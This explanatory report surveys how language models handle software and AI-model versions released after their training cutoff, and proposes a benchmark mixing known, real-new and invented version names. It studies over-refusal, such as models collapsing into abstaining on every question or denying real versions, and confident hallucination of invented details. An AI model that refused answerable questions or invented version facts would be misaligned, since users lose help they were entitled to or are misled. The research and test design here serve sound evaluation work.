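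Fine-tuning a model on new facts can stop it from admitting that it doesn't know an answer. In *SEAT*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B separately on three sets of new facts, one of them from news published after its cutoff, then asked it questions it had no way of answering. Human judges found that after ordinary fine-tuning, it never admitted that it didn't know. One question was whose death Kevin Farrell announced on April 21, 2025 (Pope Francis's). The original model replied that it had no information. After fine-tuning on unrelated, invented facts, it answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy".

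Shen and colleagues prevented most of this by freezing most of the weights and adding a second goal to the training. They copied each training example, replaced the real name with a made-up one, and penalized the model for responding to the copy differently than before. The model then admitted its ignorance 95% to 98% of the time and still learned nearly all the new facts. The same method might work for versions. A developer teaching a model the price of Fable 5.2 could include copies that mention a made-up Fable 5.7, so that the model doesn't learn to quote the same price for Fable 5.7.

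*ReCode* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to make models better at following update notes in the prompt. This avoids storing new facts in the weights, but somebody still has to supply the notes.

### Has anyone trained models on unfamiliar version names?

None of these experiments tested version names from after a model's cutoff. The closest test is a set of 258 questions that Zheng and colleagues wrote to check whether their trained models would still abstain. Some ask about other events in the same fictional years or later ones, and others ask for details that no training text contained. The abstention rate rose from 81% to 83% for Llama 3.1 and from 67% to 75% for Gemma 3, but fell from 77% to 66% for Olmo 3.

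Abstaining was the right response to all of these questions, so a model that refused to discuss any unfamiliar name would have scored 100%. A high score therefore wouldn't show that a coding assistant would keep `claude-fable-5-2` in a script and abstain only when asked for details about the model.

Google DeepMind's researchers stopped a model from disbelieving dates by changing the responses it learned from. This came closer to correcting false denials, but the researchers measured only doubts about dates. AI companies may have trained their models on unfamiliar version names without publishing the results.

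### How models learn to doubt everything

The main objection to training models to allow for what they have missed is that a model can do well in training by doubting everything recent. It can then give the same reply to every question, which is as unhelpful as adding a caveat to every answer.

Training a model to abstain when it doesn't know the answer can easily make it abstain on everything. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on a set of questions of which 12.4% were unanswerable, and it largely ignored the option to abstain. When they raised the share to 50%, it abstained on everything. *KARL* (2026) reports that fixed rewards for correct, wrong and abstaining responses often had the same result. The training method compares several responses to the same question, so once all of them are "I don't know", the model has nothing left to learn from.

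Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) explain the collapse mathematically in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*. If a model gets so many questions wrong that answering all of them loses points on average, training lowers its probability of answering. If that probability depends partly on a signal that all questions share, it also falls for questions the model could answer correctly.

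Developers normally add a penalty for straying too far from the original model, which should push p, the probability that the model answers, back up. But the effects of the reward and the penalty both contain the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Once the model has almost stopped answering, neither the reward nor the penalty can change its behavior quickly.

Che and colleagues reproduced this with a small Qwen model. On 500 questions it answered well, its median probability of answering fell from 100% to below 1% within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from the questions the model was bad at prevented the collapse. A larger model collapsed just as fast and began answering again only after more than 6,000 steps.

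Questions about versions released after the cutoff are a risky training set because a model will get most of them wrong. If they dominate the training, the model might also stop answering questions about versions it knows, such as numpy 1.24.

### Doubt that varies with the release rate and the gap

The reply to the objection is that developers can train a model to estimate how likely it is to be out of date, and leave the decision to abstain until later. In the alternative that Che and colleagues propose, the model answers every training question and reports a confidence, c, between 0 and 1. With Y equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, its score is:

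2Y + 1 − (Y − c)²

The squared term rewards accurate confidence, but on its own it could favor a model that always answers wrongly. A model that is right 30% of the time and reports 30% confidence would average 0.79 points, while one that is always wrong and reports 0% would get a full point. The bonus of 2 for a correct answer raises the first score to 1.39 and leaves the second at 1.

With this score, the small model was confident enough to answer about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the experiment doesn't show that a model would express it correctly in words.

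Separating a model's confidence from its decision to answer is useful for questions about versions because a wrong model name in a script usually does far less harm than a wrong package name. A fixed reward trains only one confidence threshold for answering. *TIAR* (2026) points out that *TruthRL* sets this threshold at 50% by scoring a correct answer 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −1. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) makes the deduction for a wrong answer adjustable and suggests 100 points for medical diagnosis, which means a threshold of about 99%, but the developer still has to choose the deduction before training.

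Scoring a model's confidence also discourages equal doubt about every series. Suppose half the questions are about whether a successor exists in a series where the chance is 92%, and half are about a series where it is 19%, as in the earlier examples. A model that always reports the average, about 56%, has an average squared error of 0.25, while one that reports the correct chance for each series has an error of 0.11.

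Some evidence suggests that models already contain part of the information they would need. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues asked six models about facts such as who coaches a team or leads a government, then trained a simple classifier on the models' internal numbers to predict which facts had changed since the cutoff. Given one changed and one unchanged fact, the classifier rated the changed one as more likely to have changed 80% to 93% of the time. Methods based on the models' confidence in their answers did no better than chance.

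If a user could check only a fifth of the facts, using the classifier to choose them would catch 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 49% for a baseline based on how often such facts change. The models can't have learned about changes that nobody had written about yet, but they may have picked up signs that a change was coming, or their training data may have run later than the researchers assumed. The study doesn't include software versions, and the classifier's ability to detect the signal doesn't prove that the model uses it when it answers.

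A developer could train this kind of doubt about versions by giving a model the release history of a series, the model's own training cutoff and today's date, asking for the chance that a successor exists, and scoring the estimate against what happened. The examples would need to include both slow and fast series, and both short and long gaps between the cutoff and today's date, or the model could again learn to give the same answer every time. They would also need outcomes the model hasn't seen, because telling a model to forget what it knows works poorly. A developer who finishes training a model several months after its data ends already has some outcomes from those months. With models like those in *DatedGPT*, a developer could use years of outcomes, since a model whose data stops in 2020 can't have learned which versions came out in 2021.

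## Looking it up: what retrieval fixes and what it leaves

Training can teach a model that Claude Fable 5.2 probably differs from Fable 5, but the model still has to get the new price from somewhere. An assistant with a search tool can find it in five steps:

1. Notice that its learned knowledge may be out of date.
2. Write a query that finds current information.
3. Choose a source that covers the right version.
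4. Believe the source when it contradicts what the model learned in training.
5. Use the information correctly.

A mistake at any step can lead an assistant to the same wrong answer it would have given without a search tool. If it got each of the five steps right 90% of the time, and the steps were independent, it would get all five right only 59% of the time (0.9⁵).

### Noticing the need

A model that has a plausible answer may never search for a better one. In LibEvoBench, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not use its search tool.

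In *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (January 2026), Vercel reports testing a coding agent on functions new in Next.js 16, its framework for building websites. Vercel says these functions were missing from models' training data. It first supplied the documentation as a *skill*, a bundle of instructions and documents that an agent can open when it decides it needs them. In 56% of cases, the agent never opened the skill.

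| Documentation | Tests passed |
|---|---|
| None | 53% |
| Skill | 53% |
| Skill, with an instruction to use it | 79% |
| Index always in the prompt | 100% |

For the last row, Vercel used AGENTS.md, a file of project instructions that many coding agents read at the start of every session. Vercel added an 8-kilobyte list of documentation files, which the agent could open as needed, and an instruction to trust those files over its training. The agent no longer had to decide whether to look for documentation.

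The wording of the instruction to use the skill also mattered. When Vercel told the agent it must open the skill, the agent read the documentation before looking at the project, and in one test it missed a necessary change to a settings file. It did better when told to explore the project first.

Vercel ran these tests itself, and it benefits if developers believe that agents write good Next.js code. The sample is also small. The pass rates all fit a total of 19 tests, so the agent probably passed 10 without documentation and 15 with the instruction.

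Records of ordinary programming suggest that agents seldom consult the kind of page that would correct them. Gao and Chen (2026), in *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, analyzed 557 coding sessions and found 3,033 occasions on which an agent searched for, read or wrote documentation. Only 1.3% involved API references, the pages that list a library's functions and parameters, while 60.5% involved instruction files such as AGENTS.md and the agents' own notes. Errors prompted 7.5% of the interactions. The study covers only files in the project, so the agents may have read more references on the web. But the figures fit Vercel's result, since Vercel put its index in a file that agents already read.

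### Writing the query

A model may put an old year in its search query. In an October 2025 forum thread, *Can we make the agent aware of the current date?*, a user of the code editor Cursor reports that its agent wrote 2024 in search queries unless someone gave it the date. Another thread, *Make Composer aware of today's date*, has the same complaint about Cursor's own model, which kept adding "dec 2024".

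When a model puts an outdated year in its search query, the mistake is hard for it to detect. A search for "latest Claude model 2024" finds accurate pages about the models of 2024. These pages match what the model learned in training, so it has no reason to search again.

Some search tools also accept a range of publication dates, and an old range excludes new pages. *Fix MCP search tools using outdated dates in date-range parameters*, from Hugging Face's open-source chat program chat-ui, describes such a case. The program's prompt told models to use the actual year for past events, "not today's year". Models treated this as a ban on the current year and filled in dates from their training data. The developers replaced the phrase and added the current date in a format that models could copy into the search tool.

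Training can also improve queries. In *Can LLMs Time Travel?*, Fan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a small, seven-billion-weight model to research questions about Chinese law. They rewarded it for correct answers without telling it how to write queries, and it learned to include dates. It wrote 502 dated queries on one set of tests and 537 on another, while rival agents wrote between 97 and 227.

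Fan and colleagues attribute the difference to training, but they had trained the rivals on the same legal questions. Their own agent also received extra reward for uncertain planning decisions and had a database that sorted laws by date. With such a database, a dated query is more likely to lead to a correct answer, so training was more likely to reward the agent for writing one.

### Finding the right version

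A good query can still lead to a page about the wrong version. *Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) compares open web search with a database of dated laws, using 115 questions about German laws amended after November 1, 2024, later than the training data of the two models tested. One question is whether a tenant can object by email to the end of a lease. The answer has been yes since January 1, 2025. Before then, the tenant had to send a signed letter.

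The database system finds the date in the question, discards every provision that wasn't in force then, and gives the model the most relevant of the rest. These are the shares of answers with the right legal conclusion:

| Information | GPT-5.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned knowledge only | 40% | 24% |
| Open web search | 47% | 63% |
| Database filtered by date | 83% | 83% to 87% |

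Many of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so a model can be right by luck. Without retrieval, neither model gave fully correct legal reasoning for any question. GPT-5.1 fully applied the right version of the law in 17% of its answers with web search, compared with 73% to 75% with the database. Web search was optional, so GPT-5.1 may often have answered from memory.

The comparison favors the database somewhat. An AI model wrote the questions from the same collection of laws, and every question includes the date that the filter needs. The prompt for the first row also told models to rely only on the legal texts they had been given, though they had received none, and Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 questions. But the gap between the database and open search is too large for these details to fully explain.

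Open search did worse when the correct answer depended on an older law. Models using open search scored 20 to 24 points lower (out of 100) on questions about events before late October 2014 than on questions about later events. The other methods showed no significant difference. GPT-5.2 reached the right conclusion slightly less often with web search (47%) than with learned knowledge alone (50%).

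Search systems may favor new pages even when their content is no better. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025), cited by Prior and colleagues, describes an experiment in which language models ranked search results. The models ranked passages higher when researchers added made-up recent dates without changing the text. Favoring recent pages would help somebody who wants the latest Claude model, but not a company that still follows ISO 9001:2015.

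An assistant can often look up software versions without a search engine. Many projects have a *lockfile*, which records the exact version of every library they use, and registries such as PyPI list the versions that exist. An assistant that takes the newest version number from PyPI may write code for a version the user hasn't installed. In the forum thread *Agent can't web search properly*, a user asked several models to check whether a list of Python libraries was out of date. One model queried the registry directly, but GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro searched the web and got only generic results.

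The assistant can learn how to call a function from the documentation for the installed version or from the library's source code, but not from a lockfile or a registry's list of versions. Le-Anh and colleagues describe a Python function that expects a setting called `baseurl`. A system that saw only the library's name wrote `base_url`, which crashed the program, while one that read the installed source code got the name right.

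Across the tests, giving the model source code reduced errors caused by undefined names to 4, compared with 24 for documentation. But the number of cases where the program ran but gave a wrong result barely changed, at 420 and 424. Reading the source helps a model use the right names but doesn't make it better at solving the problem.

### When documentation contradicts memory

An assistant that retrieves the right page may still answer from its training data. *When LLMs Lag Behind*, from April 2026, tests this with 270 changes to eight Python libraries, in which developers replaced 45 functions, altered 128 and added 97. All the changes were released after December 2023, and the 11 models tested had cutoffs before then. Ten were open models with 1.3 to 34 billion weights, and the other was GPT-4o mini.

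Each model had to write a short example using the changed function. At first, the prompt included only a brief description of the change, for example, that SciPy had removed `histogram` and programmers should use NumPy's version. The researchers then added the full documentation, an instruction to reason step by step, and finally an instruction to check the code against the documentation and rewrite it if necessary.

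Another AI model judged whether each example at least tried to follow the change, and agreed with human judges 91.4% of the time. The researchers then ran the examples that did, using the library version that introduced the change. The last column combines both results for all 2,970 attempts:

| Prompt | Followed the change | Ran, among those that followed it | Followed it and ran |
|---|---|---|---|
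| Description only | 75% | 43% | 34% |
| Plus documentation | 93% | 66% | 58% |
| Plus step-by-step reasoning | 94% | 68% | 60% |
| Plus self-check | 95% | 74% | 67% |

Documentation helped by far the most. Models that had it rarely ignored the change, but they often applied the change incorrectly. Step-by-step reasoning added little, whereas checking the finished code helped considerably, perhaps because a wrong parameter is easier to spot than to avoid.

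Altered functions were the hardest. With documentation, half of the attempts produced code that reflected the change and ran, compared with 61% for new functions and 73% for replacements. An altered function keeps its name, so a model can easily write the old parameters from memory. Many of the replacements, by contrast, had existed before the models' cutoffs.

Even with every aid, 195 attempts didn't follow the change. In 42% of these, the model ignored the change completely, and in another 16% it used only the old function. For example, GPT-4o mini had to demonstrate NumPy's new `unique_values` function, but it called the older `unique` and used the new name for a variable.

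Another 781 attempts adopted the change but failed to run. About 27% of these had wrong parameters, and 16% were written as if the function behaved differently from its description. In one example, GPT-4o mini chose the right SciPy function but misspelled the option `genz-malik` as `genz-malek`.

It is unclear how many of these failures come from a conflict with learned knowledge. The study has no comparison in which the documentation agrees with what the model learned, and 48% of the failures to run were unrelated to the change. Some of the failures may have happened because the models were small and old. The best overall was GPT-4o mini, and current models probably do much better. The test also counts code as successful if it runs, even if the result is wrong.

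Agents seldom check their work against documentation unless someone tells them to. Gao and Chen found no case in which an agent explicitly did so. After consulting documentation, agents also had about 60% lower odds of running a test within their next three actions than at comparable points in a session.

### Do newer agents still need the documentation?

Vercel has continued its tests, and by November 2026 the best agents no longer needed the documentation. In that month's results in Next.js' *AI Agent Evaluations*, five agents, including those using Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, passed every test with or without it. Some others still did better with it, including Claude Sonnet 5, which went from 82% to 100%, and Kimi K2.7 Code, which went from 75% to 93%.

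That doesn't mean the best agents can handle a version they have never seen. Next.js 16 was new in January. Claude Fable 5.1, which also passed everything, has a reliable cutoff at the end of June 2026, so it may have learned the new functions in training. Agents can also work out how a function behaves by reading the installed package.

The scoring is also generous, because an agent passes a test if any of its four attempts succeeds. The documentation column only adds passes, so it can't show where documentation made an agent worse. Scores for older agents are hard to compare with these because tests added after their last run count as failures. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 43% to 75% with documentation, but 75% may be the highest score it could have reached.

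Nuxt's *AI Agent Evaluations*, which covers another web framework, also reports how often agents succeed on the first attempt, the rate that applies to a programmer who asks only once. In December 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had a success rate of 97% but solved only 84% of the tasks on its first try.

Google DeepMind ran a similar test on code that calls its Gemini models. It built a skill that lists the current models and the libraries for calling them, with sample code and links to the documentation, then tested models on 117 requests. Without the skill, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Flash passed only 6.8%. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 28.2% without the skill and 96.6% with it, according to The Decoder's *Google's new Gemini API Agent Skill patches the knowledge gap*. The older Gemini 2.5 models gained much less.

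Google counted a response as a failure if it used one of the company's old libraries, so the test shows that models switched to the new ones but not that the code worked. Google also has a commercial interest in this switch. Some of the remaining failures came from requests that named Gemini 2.0 models, and one of those requests was only about how to stop long answers from arriving in pieces. Guidance that always directs agents to the newest version can interfere with requests about an older one.

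A skill can become outdated just like a model. Google warns that users have to update its skill by hand, and that an old copy could eventually do "more harm than good".

### Delay, needless searches and bad pages

A developer could have an assistant search before every answer, but this would be slow, expensive and sometimes less accurate. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested nine models on 1,188 questions, half of which had no definite answer. A model got credit for a correct answer to the first half and for declining to answer the second. These are the averages:

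| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Correctly declined | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| Cost per correct response | 382 | 765 |

Search doubled token use, counting each search as 500 tokens. More searching didn't always help. When OpenAI's o4-mini could search up to 19 times, its accuracy stopped improving after about seven searches, and it declined fewer unanswerable questions the more it searched.

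Search made models worse at some questions, including those with false premises, where the share they correctly declined fell from 70% to 61%. A model that searched for the features of Python 3.26, for example, would find forum posts predicting its release. Few people write pages saying that a version doesn't exist. Xie and colleagues found that models declined more often when the search results included evidence against the premise. Searching a registry provides such evidence when it returns no matching version.

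Web pages are also less reliable as a source of exact text. Fan and colleagues found that search results often cut laws short or mixed them with commentary. Their agent, using a database of 16 Chinese laws in all their historical versions, scored 96.7 out of 100 for reciting articles as they stood in a given year. The best rival with web search scored 54.0, and the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 63.3 from memory. The agent's high score is expected, since the database contains the exact text. On the other six tasks, the agent averaged 49.1, about the same as DeepSeek-V3.2 at 48.4.

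Some assistants have no network access, for example because a company doesn't want its code to leave its computers. They can still read the lockfile and the installed libraries. Next.js has included its documentation in the package since version 16.2, so upgrading the framework also upgrades the documentation. From version 16.3, it also adds a notice to AGENTS.md that this is "NOT the Next.js you know", with an instruction to read the relevant guide before writing code. The bundled documentation helps with the installed version, but an assistant without network access still can't find out whether a newer one exists.

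### Training or retrieval?

The two remedies correct different parts of each failure:

| Failure | What supplies the fact | What makes the model seek it | What makes the model accept it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using an old version by default | Retrieval from a registry | A standing instruction, or training to allow for newer releases | Usually nothing more, since models mostly use versions they are given |
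| Inventing a version | Retrieval from a registry | Training to recognize a guess | Often an installation error |
| Denying a real version | Retrieval from release notes or a list of models | Training to treat an unfamiliar name as possibly new | Training, since some models doubt genuine search results |
| Mixing up versions | Retrieval from the installed code, matching documentation or a dated legal database | Documentation already listed in the prompt | Full documentation and a self-check, perhaps with training |

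The best argument for relying mainly on retrieval is that training can't include a release that hasn't happened yet. A registry or legal database can have the new version the same day, and one correction reaches every model that uses it. Retraining takes much longer and can damage other knowledge. Retrieval also works with models that developers can't retrain. The German database at least doubled the share of right conclusions for two models without changing their weights. Vercel's index shows that developers can even provide help without relying on the model to detect that it needs it.

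But an index covers only the topics somebody prepared it for. Users rarely say that their question depends on a version, and no prompt can list the documentation for every library, law and standard they might mention. The best argument for relying mainly on training is that a trained habit applies to all of these. It also works without a network, and it determines whether the model accepts what it retrieves. Companies can keep deployment gaps short by releasing new models often, which leaves fewer facts to look up.

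The argument for retrieval is stronger for anything that has changed since the cutoff, because without it even a perfectly trained model can only answer "I don't know". But retrieval alone can also bring no improvement, as happened with Vercel's optional skill. When Fan and colleagues trained a version of their agent without the legal database, its average reward at the end of training was 0.47 instead of 0.56. It could still search the web, but it had no reliable source for the text of old laws.

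## How to test a model on versions it cannot know

A developer deciding between training and retrieval needs to know which errors an assistant makes and how often. A good test mixes questions about versions the model knows, real versions released after its cutoff, and made-up versions. If the test covered only real new versions, a model could score well by accepting every name as real, and if it covered only made-up versions, a model could score well by rejecting every name. Building the test requires only a way to send prompts to the model and a spreadsheet.

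### Choosing the names

Suppose the test takes place in early December 2026, on the assistant whose training cutoff is the end of June. The tester collects 100 names:

| Group | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Known | 20 | numpy 1.24.3, Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Real, from after the cutoff | 40 | Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| Invented | 40 | Claude Opus 5.2, Claude Haiku 5 |

The real new names should not have been public before the cutoff. Python 3.15 and ISO 9001:2026 are unsuitable because the assistant could have learned both names from published plans. GPT-6.1 Astra doesn't fit any group because OpenAI named it but never released it.

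Invented names are harder to choose because they may turn out to exist. *PhantomBench* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) built 62,411 names for things that don't exist by recombining parts of real ones, then discarded any that appeared in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. A later web search still flagged as existing 4.6% of the names it checked. For versions, a registry or the developer's release notes give a more definite answer about what exists. The best candidates are numbers a developer has already skipped. Anthropic went from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, so it is unlikely to release an Opus 5.2 now.

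The invented names also have to be as plausible as the real ones, or a model can tell them apart by appearance. "Haiku 5" arguably looks more likely than the real "Haiku 5.5", so the tester should balance plausibility across the whole list. To check this, the tester can ask an older model, released before any of the 40 new versions, how likely each name is to be real. Its training data contains none of the answers, so its average estimate should be about the same for the real and invented names.

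### What to ask

For each name, the tester makes two separate requests. In one, the tester asks whether the version exists and how probable that is. In the other, the tester sets an ordinary task that assumes it exists, such as writing a script that uses it. Models more often treat an invented name as real when the question assumes it is. Jung and Gonen found that six widely used models treated an invented name as real in 16.2% of responses when asked whether it existed, and in 33.4% when asked what it meant. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, on a smaller set of invented terms, the figures were 6% and 42%.

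The wording should be identical for all three groups, because tone matters too. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) tested models on programming requests that nobody could fulfill. The models wrote baseless code for 64% of the requests worded as work on internal documentation, but only 43% of those worded as questions from a learner. Each request had only one wording, so part of the difference may come from the requests themselves.

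The tester then repeats everything under four conditions, with and without today's date in the prompt and with and without a search tool. Adding the date shows whether the model denies fewer new versions when it can work out how much time has passed since its training cutoff. Adding search shows whether it looks names up and accepts what it finds. With 100 names, two requests per name and four conditions, the test requires 800 prompts, each in a fresh conversation.

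### What to count

| Measure | Names | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| False denial | 40 real new | The model says the version doesn't exist, or replaces it with an older one |
| False acceptance | 40 invented | The model states that the version exists |
| Invented contents | 80 unfamiliar | The model gives a wrong or made-up price, setting or function without calling it a guess |
| Needless caveat | 20 known | The model warns that a settled fact may have changed |
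| Decision to search | All 100 | The model searches for an unfamiliar name, or wastes a search on a known one |

Keeping an invented name in a script isn't by itself a false acceptance. A model that keeps the user's `claude-opus-5-2` and says it can't confirm the name has responded sensibly. Dasu and colleagues count this kind of response as a hallucination, which makes sense for their invented packages because of the risk of slopsquatting.

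The tester should check for invented details even when a model declines to answer. Of the 64 such responses that Jung and Gonen read, 17.2% contained false information about something related. For real versions, the tester can look up whether each wrong detail belongs to another version or to none, as Cipollone and colleagues did.

A second AI model can grade the responses if people check a sample. The grader that Dasu and colleagues used matched human labels on 94% of 138 responses for whether the model had hallucinated, refused or answered correctly, but on only 67% for how the model had hallucinated, for example confidently or with a warning. A program can check some things, such as whether the model changed the version name in the script.

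### Why accuracy misleads

Suppose three models all recognize the 20 known names. One denies that any of the other 80 exist, another accepts them all, and the third says it can't tell. Accuracy here is the share of names that a model correctly labels as real or invented:

| Response to the 80 unfamiliar names | Accuracy | False denials | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denies them all | 60% | 40 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
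| Accepts them all | 60% | 0 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Says it can't tell | 20% | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

Without search, the third model gives the only justified response but gets by far the lowest accuracy. The other two make opposite mistakes and both score 60%, which is also the average for a model that guessed 50/50 on each unfamiliar name.

Qian and colleagues had a similar problem with questions about the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. The rate stayed the same in 78% of months, so a model could score 78% by always answering "unchanged". They calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged months, then averaged the three, which reduced that score to one third. This doesn't help here, because the first two models each get two of the three groups entirely right and would both score 67%.

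Reporting the two error rates separately shows whether a model's mistakes are mostly unsupported answers or false refusals. A low rate of one error can come with a high rate of the other. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares training methods on equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The method that led models to refuse unanswerable questions most reliably also led to the highest rate of false refusals.

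With 40 names in a group, each rate is approximate. If a model denies 10 of the 40 real versions, its false-denial rate is 25%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 14% to 40%. Forty names are enough to distinguish a model that seldom denies new versions from one that usually does, but not to rank two models with similar rates.

### Scoring probabilities

Error rates alone would still favor a model that answers "I can't tell" to everything, including names it could have looked up. Asking for probabilities helps. If a model gives a probability p that a version is real, and y is 1 for a real version and 0 for an invented one, its *Brier score* for that name is:

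(p − y)²

The score is averaged over all the names, and lower is better. Li and colleagues note in their forecasting study that a model that always assigns 50% gets 0.25. In the example, all three models assign 100% to the known names and score 0 on them. The model that assigns 0% to the other 80 names scores 1 on each of the 40 real new versions, and the model that assigns them 100% scores 1 on each of the 40 invented names, so both average 0.40 over the 100 names. The model that assigns them 50% averages 0.20, the best of the three.

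If the invented names are as plausible as the real ones, a model without search can't be expected to score below 0.25 on the 80 unfamiliar names. A much lower score would suggest that the model had learned some of the new versions or that the invented names look different. With search, the score should fall toward 0. If it doesn't, the tester should check whether the model searched and whether its answers reflected the results. Zheng and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B declined to answer 72.5% of questions on average across several retrieval methods, even when the relevant facts were in its context.

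However, half of the unfamiliar names in this test are invented, while most version names in real requests are probably real. A model that says 90% for every unfamiliar name may be well suited to ordinary use and still do badly here. The tester can correct for this without running anything again, by giving the real names more weight:

| Probability given for every unfamiliar name | Brier score, half real | Brier score, 90% real |
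|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.10 |

Denying everything scores as badly as accepting everything in the first column, but far worse in the second. Publishing both columns lets readers use the one closer to their situation. Probabilities also let a developer wait until after the test to choose the confidence threshold for acting.

### The safest items

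The test depends on the 40 new versions being unknown to the model, and a stated cutoff doesn't guarantee that. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) describes a study that needed events GPT-4o mini hadn't learned about. The researchers checked 20 events and dropped the 12 that the model reliably knew. *FutureBench* (2026) has 1,827 questions about events before the tested models' cutoffs and 1,802 about later ones. The models also answer each question without supporting text, so that the benchmark measures what they know instead of relying on the dates.

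To test whether a model knows about new versions, a tester can have it choose each version's release date from four similar dates. This is better than asking whether it has heard of them, since GPT-5 could often pick out financial facts that it said it didn't know. With 40 versions, a model that is guessing should get about 10 right. It would get 16 or more only about 3% of the time, so a model that scores that high probably knows some of the versions.

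The safest test items are versions released after the tested model itself, because its training data can't include them, whatever its true cutoff. Llama 4 Scout came out before numpy 2.2.5, so it was the best test of whether models had guessed that version.

A model may still know about a later version if a developer announced its name long before the release, updated the hosted model without renaming it, or added news to the system prompt. Testing downloaded weights avoids the last two problems. For a hosted model, the tester should use a dated identifier such as `gpt-5-mini-2025-08-07` if there is one. The main drawback is having to wait for new releases. Popular software libraries will produce 40 quickly, but it takes much longer to collect 40 new AI models, and the tested model may have a successor by then.

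### Names that change status

If the tester invents a library's next bug-fix release, the developers may publish a real release with that number the following week. Choosing numbers the developers have already skipped reduces this risk. The tester should also save the registry's list of versions on the day of the test and score the answers against that list. Churilov had to recheck every invented package name in an earlier study for the same reason.

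If the tester publishes the list, later models may learn the answers from it. Publication could also make the invented names familiar, as books and tutorials did for PHP 6. The real new names will stop being useful even if the tester keeps them secret, since every model trained in 2027 will probably know Claude Fable 5.2. Zheng and colleagues avoided this by inventing events for 2030 to 2035, but testers can't do that with real releases. It is therefore better to publish the method and make a new list for each model. Jung and Gonen plan to release their program for generating names partly so that others can make new lists.

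### Dates the tester did not supply

The condition without a date may contain one anyway, because the API can add a hidden system message. In August 2025, Willison asked GPT-5 for the current date through OpenAI's API without supplying it, and the model answered correctly (Willison, 2025, *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*). Adding his own system prompt didn't remove the hidden date. A developer's forum post, *TO OPENAI*, quotes a hidden message with both a current date and a knowledge cutoff. In an older thread, *Unwanted injection into new GPT-4o model system messages by OpenAI*, a reply on OpenAI's behalf confirmed that the company added a cutoff for GPT-4o mini because the model made more mistakes about the previous year's events without it.

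A hidden date can also interfere with a test when the tester supplies a different date. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* describes a February 2026 test in which a developer told four models to behave as though it were February 6. GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models did so, but GPT-5 mini answered February 12, the date in the hidden message, and pointed out the conflict. A model that notices two dates may also conclude that somebody is testing it.

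The search tool can also add a date to the model's context. According to an August 2026 forum report, *Hosted web_search tool injects a UTC "current date" into the model context*, attaching OpenAI's search tool increased a short request from 61 tokens to 4,497, even though the model never searched. The added text included the UTC date, which was already a day ahead of the user's local date. A comparison between "no date, no search" and "no date, search" would then vary both search access and the date.

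A tester can check whether the model already has the date by asking for it before each condition. If the model gives the right date without help, the tester can't call that condition undated. Running downloaded weights with a search tool the tester built gives more control. Even then, search results usually contain dates, so the model goes without one only until its first search.

### Pretending that the cutoff is earlier

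Instead of waiting for new releases, a tester could tell a model to act as if its cutoff were earlier, such as 2023, and treat every later version as new. But in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, such instructions usually worked on direct questions about facts and seldom on questions where a later event only influenced the answer. They worked in about 70% of cases for the meanings of words. For example, a model with a pretend cutoff around 2010 should describe "TikTok" as the sound of a clock instead of an app.

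Asai and colleagues improved on the plain instruction by having the model restate its pretend cutoff and then give a relevant fact with its year before answering. They tested this on 900 historical events that Llama 3.3 70B could date correctly. They asked the model whether each event had ever occurred, using pretend cutoffs from zero to nine years before the event. The plain instruction succeeded 72.0% of the time on average, and adding the two statements raised this to 89.5%.

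In a test that treats a pretend cutoff as the present, the model passes by answering "No" to questions about anything later. A flat denial is the error to look for in a version test, because the model should allow for unseen releases after its cutoff.

A model told to pretend its cutoff is earlier can also change its answer while still using what it knows. Li and colleagues compared two models on forecasting questions from the last quarter of 2024, after GPT-5.1's cutoff but before the one they list for DeepSeek-V3.2. DeepSeek was told to ignore the outcomes, yet its forecasts were more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.136 against 0.204 for GPT-5.1. The two did about equally well on questions that were new to both, so DeepSeek apparently still used the outcomes. Models trained to reason at length leaked more in this study. They had done better than others in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for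 LLMs?*, but that paper counted only whether the answer changed. Pretend cutoffs may be useful for trying out the wording of a version test, but they are a poor substitute for versions the model has never seen.

### The nearest existing tests

The closest test for code is the September 2026 benchmark by Dasu and colleagues. They gave 17 open models 270 requests that nobody could fulfill, including requests to use packages that don't exist, and 91 similar requests that were possible. Overall, the models produced baseless code for 54% of the impossible requests and refused 31%. The rates were much higher for some kinds of invented software:

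| What doesn't exist | All 17 models | The five largest |
|---|---|---|
| JavaScript packages on npm | 94% | 87% |
| Rust packages | 87% | 84% |
| C header files | 76% | 68% |
| Python modules on PyPI | 63% | 50% |
| Go modules | 63% | 50% |
| Java functions and libraries | 33% | 15% |

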